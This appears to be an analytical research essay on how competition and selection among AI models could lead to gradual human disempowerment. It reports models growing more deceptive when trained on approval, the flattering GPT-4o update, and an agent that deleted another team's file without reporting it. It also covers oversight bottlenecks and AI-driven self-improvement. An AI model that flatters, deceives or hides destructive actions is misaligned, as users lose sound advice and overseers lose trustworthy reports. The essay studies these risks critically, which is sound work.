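| Disinformation in campaign messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouraging unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

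Misbehaviour increased in nine of the ten cases, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate and more popular.

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms. Llama, for example, wrote about one more misleading sales pitch in every 300. A company sending a million pitches would still send about 3,000 more misleading ones, and few customers would be likely to notice.

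The experiment is weaker evidence that dishonesty won over the audience. Qwen's misleading sales claims increased by about 40% even though it won only 50.5% of its sales contests, barely more than chance. Some of the increase may therefore come from the extra training itself. Training another copy on randomly chosen pitches would help separate the effect of extra training from that of the audience's choices, much as removing rewards does in a simulated market. El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, and participants preferred the trained Llama's in 520 of 925 cases. This confirms that its advantage extends to real readers, but not that they preferred the false claims.

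### An update that users liked

OpenAI went through the same loop with real users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter people, validate their doubts, and encourage anger and impulsive decisions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

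The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, none of which specifically tracked flattery, and the small group of users who tried it before release liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI trusted the users and released the update. Over the next two days, early usage and feedback convinced OpenAI that the release had been a mistake. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, 28 April.

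Two years earlier, Hendrycks had predicted that training on human approval could produce this kind of flattery. But the episode also supports Boudry and Friederich, since OpenAI, like a breeder, noticed an unwanted trait and removed it within days. OpenAI has since said that it will treat problems such as deception as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good.

This update flattered people so heavily that the problem soon became obvious, but a company might not catch a slightly flattering model, which could pass the same tests and stay in use. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. This should help with advice that people regret a month later, but it would help less if they never found out that the advice was bad, or if they came to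 depend on the model and remained satisfied with it.

### Whether buyers punish misbehaviour

Buyers can choose among AI models that differ enormously in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

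Across 25 such scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. Rates for Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had the seven lowest rates, and these companies' models also lead Epoch AI's index of capabilities. A developer can therefore build a very capable model without accepting frequent cheating, which favours the domestication view.

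These cheating rates don't measure sales, so they don't show whether customers favored models that cheat less. Customers may have chosen OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for their capabilities, and the developers may have reduced cheating for their own reasons. Publishing the rates could still affect sales by giving buyers information about a trait they can't easily observe. For example, a freight company that can't check every booking could compare two models' rates before signing a contract.

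Users notice some misbehaviour. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public complaints about AI agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. The complaints are unverified, and an AI classifier sorted them. It rated about a fifth as involving harm that was at least costly to repair, and labelled 43% as overeagerness and 9% as sycophancy. Programmers write many of the posts on these sites, so the proportions may differ elsewhere. But people are probably more likely to complain about an agent that does too much than about one that agrees with them too often. If so, complaints would push developers to fix overeagerness sooner than sycophancy.

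### What this adds to competition among firms

Selection among models can increase delegation without any manager deciding to delegate more. Suppose freight managers give lower ratings to agents that keep interrupting them for approval. The vendor trains the next version to ask less often, and at each company it takes over a tenth of the decisions that people still made. Three companies that had delegated 20%, 50% and 80% of their decisions now delegate 28%, 55% and 82%.

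If the companies are the same size, average delegation has risen by 5 points, more than five times the rise that selection among them produced in a year. In the Price equation, this rise is part of the transmission term, even though no company changed its policy. The rise also makes the companies more alike, which weakens later selection.

Retraining on what sold can also strengthen the second premise, since a model that gets better at profitable work makes delegation more profitable. It may strengthen the fifth too. If a vendor trains its agent on shortlists that managers approved, the agent will produce shortlists that managers are less likely to question. This is good if the carriers on them are better, but a busy manager may not be able to tell whether they are better or only look better.

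The same loop gives regulators and large customers an easier target, because far fewer companies develop leading models than use them. OpenAI withdrew the flattering update from everyone in about a day, whereas persuading thousands of freight companies to restore human approval could take years. But a fault that a developer misses also reaches all its customers, including those that were careful about what they delegated.

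## Whether it matters that the models do not learn on the job

A vendor's shortlisting agent does not improve between releases, but freight companies that rely on it more can still outgrow the rest. The five premises support the claim that gradual disempowerment can happen without learning on the job, though this depends on how good the frozen models are. The premises do not show that more learning would make the scenario no likelier and no faster, or that governments could not reduce the risk by regulating learning.

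### How good a frozen model has to be

Competition can spread the practice of delegating authority to AI only if AI is good enough to hold jobs that carry authority. If it isn't, companies that put it in those jobs lose money, and competition favours companies that keep people in them.

How good it has to be depends on the stakes. Suppose an experienced purchasing clerk makes a bad booking 2% of the time, each bad booking costs $200, and her time costs $6 per booking. That comes to an average of $10. A frozen model that costs 50 cents per booking is cheaper if

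error rate × 200 + 0.50 < 10

which means an error rate below 4.75%. On a year-long contract, a mistake might cost $50,000 and the clerk might spend $400 worth of time, for an average of $1,400. The model then has to be wrong less than 2.8% of the time, even if it costs nothing to run. As the stakes rise, her wages matter less, and the model has to come closer to her accuracy.

This calculation doesn't depend on how the model got its error rate. But the clerk may have started with mistakes on 10% of bookings and improved over a year, whereas a frozen model that starts at 5% stays there. On routine loads the model is much cheaper than a beginner and slightly more expensive than an experienced clerk, so a company whose clerks rarely stay long would prefer the model.

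Some software passed the threshold long ago without learning on the job. Lenders have used credit scores to decide loan applications for decades, although the scoring formula does not learn from one applicant to the next. But the scenario requires AI to reach the threshold in many jobs, including those where people now rely on experience.

### Patel's argument that learning is what is missing

Dwarkesh Patel, who also wrote about fully automated firms, has argued in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025) that models fall short in most such jobs because they don't learn. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly anything a person can.) He spent perhaps more than a hundred hours trying to get language models to help with his podcast. He asked them to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays, and rated their work five out of ten. His main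 complaint was that they did not get better. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things about what he and the audience liked.

He compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one try. When a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes instructions for the next, who has to play from those alone. Nobody learns the saxophone this way, however good the instructions become. Models can pick up his preferences within a session but lose them when it ends, and summaries of earlier work leave out too much. The coding agent Claude Code would sometimes undo an improvement they had worked on together because the summary omitted the reason for it.

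Patel concluded that if AI progress stopped in June 2025, less than 25% of white-collar employment would disappear. Models would do many tasks, but they could not "operate as actual employees". His distinction is close to the one between delegating tasks and delegating authority. If he was right, competition among companies using 2025 models would have automated a lot of work but left most decisions with people.

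The Dwarkesh Podcast (2025) essay was a response to Trenton Bricken, an Anthropic researcher, who thought that companies could automate white-collar jobs within five years even without further progress, because data on those jobs is easy to collect. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to the essay and took a position between the two. He doubted that companies could automate white-collar work on a massive scale without further progress, but he thought that something other than the inability to learn on the job held models back in most useful tasks. In software engineering, for example, they could not match a person given three hours, usually because they got confused or were bad at acting on their own.

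This disagreement matters because retraining can fix confusion. If Greenblatt is right, frozen models can reach the threshold in many jobs simply because each new version is better than the last. New models have since raised the best success rate on the Remote Labor Index about sixfold. But none of those Epoch AI tested in November 2026 met Epoch's standard for employees, so Patel's conclusion about real employees has held up longer than one might have expected.

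### What agents can remember in late 2026

In December 2025, Patel predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast website that AI companies would probably release something they would call continual learning within a year. He thought human-level learning on the job might take another five to ten years.

Agents now have memories that last. Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes "dreaming", which helps Claude organize its memories and correct mistakes. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) is a guide to agents that run indefinitely and decide how and when to act across many sessions. The company's *How Warp builds self-improving agents on Claude* (2026) describes a customer's development pattern for "self-improving agents".

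A company that rents a frozen model without memory in late 2026 is therefore choosing to, since it could add memory and let the agent learn on the job. Patel's saxophone example suggests a limit to what the agent would learn. Notes are good for recording facts, such as which carriers cancel in bad weather, but worse for conveying skills that people struggle to put into words. Buying space on trucks takes both, so an agent with good notes could soon know more about carriers than any clerk does and still be unable to tell from a phone call that a driver is about to quit.

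Researchers are also working on models that change their own weights. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses a paper in which Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a language model repair a broken version of itself, a task that larger models did better. The result removes some of the technical barrier between training a model and using it. However, it is much easier to check whether a model has repaired deliberate damage than whether it has learned a trade from customers who give vague or contradictory feedback.

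### Who controls a job when AI does most of it

Until AI can do a whole job, people may keep control of it with a small share of the work. Suppose that winning a freight contract takes ten hours, of which eight go on research, calculations and paperwork, and two on talking to the customer and settling the terms. If AI does the eight hours' work instantly, a manager can handle

10 ÷ 2 = 5

times as many contracts. However fast the AI becomes, she can't handle more than that, because each contract still needs two hours of her time.

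She does 20% of the job but controls all of it, because no contract takes effect until she agrees to it. If she turns one down because its schedule leaves the drivers no time to sleep, the AI's work on it is worth nothing.

This works only if her two hours include a real decision. If the last 20% of the work were loading the trucks, the people who did it could stop the business by going on strike, but they would not choose its customers. She also needs time to understand what she is agreeing to, and that time is harder to find as the number of contracts grows. And unless the company wins five times as many contracts, it needs only one manager instead of five. The other four lose their influence over the job, even though a person still controls it.

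The company also has more reason to automate her position. Removing her two hours would have saved a fifth of the labour on each contract before AI, but now it would save all the remaining labour and remove the limit on how many contracts the company can handle. The Decoder reports that human code review has likewise become the bottleneck in Anthropic's own work.

Whether the models learn on the job could determine how long she keeps her position. The last part of a job to be automated often depends on what someone has learned over years, such as which customers say yes before they have asked their boss. A frozen model may never be able to do that part, but an agent that follows her calls for a year and remembers how each deal turned out might. The scenario can happen without learning on the job, but that claim is much safer for routine decisions than for those that depend on experience.

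### How much learning changes the speed

More learning would make the scenario faster if it made delegation more profitable. In the simple model of selection between two kinds of company, if learning raised the delegators' growth advantage from 2 percentage points a year to 20, the takeover time would fall from about 220 years to 22.

Nobody has measured so large an effect. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) shows what learning can be worth in a single part of a business, using five years of Bosch data on 25 product configurations. A model that predicts when machines will need maintenance has to learn about each new configuration without forgetting the old ones. Retraining it on everything is often impractical because the machines produce too much data to keep. Methods designed for continual learning reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with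 the alternatives, some of which also learned from new data.

If a manufacturer spent 5% of its revenue on maintenance, a 40% cut would save 2% of revenue. If each 1% saved adds 1 point of growth, as in the earlier example of freight brokers, better learning in this one area would add 2 points a year, which is the slow case. To reach 20 points, a company would need similar gains in many parts of its business at once.

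Learning can also make the advantage grow over time. Let the advantage start at s₀ and rise by g each year. The takeover time T then satisfies

s₀T + ½gT² = ln(81)

With a starting advantage of 2 points that rises by half a point a year, the takeover lasts about 38 years instead of 220. By the end, the advantage has reached 21 points, which may be unrealistic, since most learning slows down eventually. If the advantage stops rising at 5 points, the takeover lasts about 90 years.

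Companies that delegate more would give their agents more experience to learn from. Whether this helps them against rivals depends on who keeps what the agents learn. If the freight company owns its agent's memory, its early start can turn into a lasting lead. If the vendor pools the lessons from all its customers, every customer gets the improvement, and only companies that don't use the agent fall behind. Patel expects so much pooling that one AI in effect practises every job in the economy. But he expects progress on continual learning to come in stages, so he doesn't expect runaway gains for the developer that makes the first advance.

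Memory also makes habits easier to keep. In the earlier example, an industry lost a fifth of its accumulated rise in delegation each year, and the rise stopped at 4.75 points. If the agents' memory survived changes of staff and halved the loss to a tenth, the rise would stop at 9.5 points. A company could also copy the memory into each new branch. A rival that rents the same model within a week would still lack the company's five years of notes, so private memory may slow copying between companies while making it easier within them.

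Learning on the job could strengthen or weaken human control. An agent that learns from corrections can pick up preferences that its owners never wrote down, such as the clerk's refusal to book an exhausted driver. That would support Christiano's case that an automated company can still serve its shareholders. A frozen model without memory has a different advantage for its owners, because they have to write down what they want, so other people can read and change it. Learning through written memories keeps some of this advantage, but learning through changes to the weights does not. Greenblatt thought that better continual learning might come through "neuralese", which stores a model's thinking in a form that people can't read, and that this would greatly increase the risk of misalignment.

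Frequent retraining would make all these effects less dependent on learning on the job. In another reply to Patel's essay, a writer of the forecast *AI 2027* described a gradual transition in which developers retrain a model on data from its work every week and eventually every day. A purchasing agent without a memory could keep booking an unreliable carrier for months if it were retrained yearly, but only until the next day if it were retrained daily. The freight company would hardly notice the difference between daily retraining and an agent that learned by itself, although the vendor would still decide what went into each update.

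### Whether limits on learning would reduce the risk

A government worried about gradual disempowerment could limit how AI learns or limit what companies delegate to it. The choice matters more where competition is strong. Suppose a company saves 5% of its revenue by letting a frozen model decide alone, and 10% with a model that learns on the job. If competition is strong and each 1% saved adds 1 point of growth a year, the model's learning adds 5 points. If competition is weak because customers rarely switch, and each 1% saved adds only 0.2 points, it adds 1 point.

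The government can ban learning on the job, put a tax of 6% of revenue on companies that let AI decide alone, or do both. The table gives the growth advantage of companies that delegate, in percentage points a year.

| Models and competition | No limits | Ban on learning | Tax on delegation | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frozen, weak | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Learning, weak | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
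| Frozen, strong | 5 | 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Learning, strong | 10 | 5 | 4 | −1 |

If models learn on the job, banning that learning halves the advantage of delegating to them. Under strong competition, the takeover then takes about 88 years instead of 44, which leaves more time to respond. The ban does not reverse the direction, because delegating to models that don't learn is still profitable, and it has no effect if the models weren't learning anyway.

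The tax reverses the shift toward delegation only while the models are frozen, because models that learn on the job save companies more than the tax costs. A ban on learning can therefore decide whether the tax works, even though the ban would not have been enough by itself. The government could get the same result without a ban by raising the tax to 11%, but it would have to keep raising it as the models improved, and companies that profited from delegation would lobby against each increase.

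In this example, weakening competition cuts the advantage from 10 points to 2, while banning learning on the job cuts it only to 5. This fits Critch's view that people should try to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safer. But the figures are invented, and if learning multiplied the savings by ten instead of two, banning it would matter more than weakening competition.

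A ban on learning would help most where lack of experience is the only thing keeping AI below the threshold for authority. A manager who settles contract terms, for example, might keep her job as long as agents could not learn from her decisions. The ban would then protect human control directly, until a retrained model could do her job without that experience.

Such a ban would be difficult to write. If a company keeps a spreadsheet of missed pickups and a frozen model reads it every morning, the system as a whole learns on the job, and few legislators would want to outlaw the spreadsheet. They could more easily ban changes to a deployed model's weights, since the developer usually controls those. Vendors would then put more effort into external memories and frequent retraining.

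The debate about limiting pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, gives a reason to expect such a shift. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A limit on pretraining loss would have treated them as almost equal. Developers could also use the time before the next permitted step to find better training methods, so a limit on one kind of learning could speed up another.

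A company can also get around limits on delegation by keeping a manager who approves everything without reading it. But these limits apply to what people stand to lose, which is control over decisions. A rule that a person must have the time, information and power to refuse a contract makes sense whether the AI that drafted it is frozen, retrained daily or learning by itself.

### Whether models still do not improve themselves

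The argument about competition does not require any model to improve itself, although some self-improvement is now part of how developers build AI.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public be able to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee it and how companies divide their computing power. In September 2026 the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from about 1% early in the year. A Reuters story carried by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, reports that AI collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did not work fully autonomously in any part that the company measured.

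About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time that month. The company said it screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. That is over 21,000 blocked decisions in a month, far more than a few managers could examine carefully.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up this research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's main estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace. METR tentatively attributes 80% of the acceleration to AI. If so, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

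The estimate is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. It may also not apply to work without clear right answers. Still, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research. Some of these results surprised specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI that builds better AI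 in turn.)

Data from OpenAI show an even sharper change, but its cause is less clear. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, draws on the company's measurements of 13 models on a fixed set of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

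AI need not have caused this. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company solved its pretraining problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and then used computing power that was already available. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but considers it the default explanation unless someone offers a better one. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broader measures of capability also show no matching break in the trend. The Anthropic study is better evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because METR could interview staff and examine internal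 data.

AI agents outside the leading laboratories also improve other models. *Weight Coding* (Subbian, 2026) describes an agent that directly edits the weights of the models behind Pinterest's recommendations, testing each change and building on the ones that work. In live tests, the number of items each user saved from the edited part of the recommendation system rose by 8.4% to 10.7%. The recommendation models did not learn from their own work, but another AI improved them in a way that served the company's business goals.

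In all of these cases, AI does a growing part of the work that makes the next AI better, but no model is rewriting itself without people. Researchers at Anthropic still lead most of the work there, and people set the goals that Pinterest's agent followed.

### How competition and AI research feed each other

Like other companies, AI developers have to decide how much work to delegate to AI. If AI can double the pace of research, a developer that refuses to use it will probably fall behind, so developers have a reason to give agents more of the research and to shorten human review where it causes delays. Their models then improve sooner, which makes delegation more profitable for the customers who rent them. Developers use those customers' payments to buy more computing power, some of which they use for more AI research.

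Suppose a freight company's models get 5% of year-long contracts wrong, must get below the earlier threshold of 2.8% to replace an experienced clerk, and have an error rate that halves every year. They would reach the threshold in about ten months, or in about five if AI doubles the pace of research and the error rate halves every six months. The company's agent would not have to learn on the job in either case, because the improvement comes with each new version.

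A faster pace also gives governments less time. If a law on delegation takes two years to pass, the models it applies to will make a quarter as many mistakes as the models legislators had in mind. At double the pace, they will make a sixteenth as many. A liability law could therefore lose much of its force before it takes effect.

Automating AI research could also lead to models that learn on the job sooner. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that AI would learn as easily as a person in any white-collar job by 2032. The *AI 2027* writer agreed with much of his reasoning but put the date at the end of 2028, because automated research would compress years of progress into months. Greenblatt expected developers to automate AI research fully before any AI could learn on the job as efficiently as the best people. If the *AI 2027* writer or Greenblatt is right, the period in which models do not learn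 on the job is likely to be temporary, and competition among developers makes it shorter.

Kaplan argues that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight because alignment is so uncertain. Competition makes this hard for outsiders to check. Pachocki published OpenAI's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), even though they give rivals a clearer picture of the company's position, because he considered shared safety measures more urgent. Anthropic gave METR unusual access, but METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers move faster.
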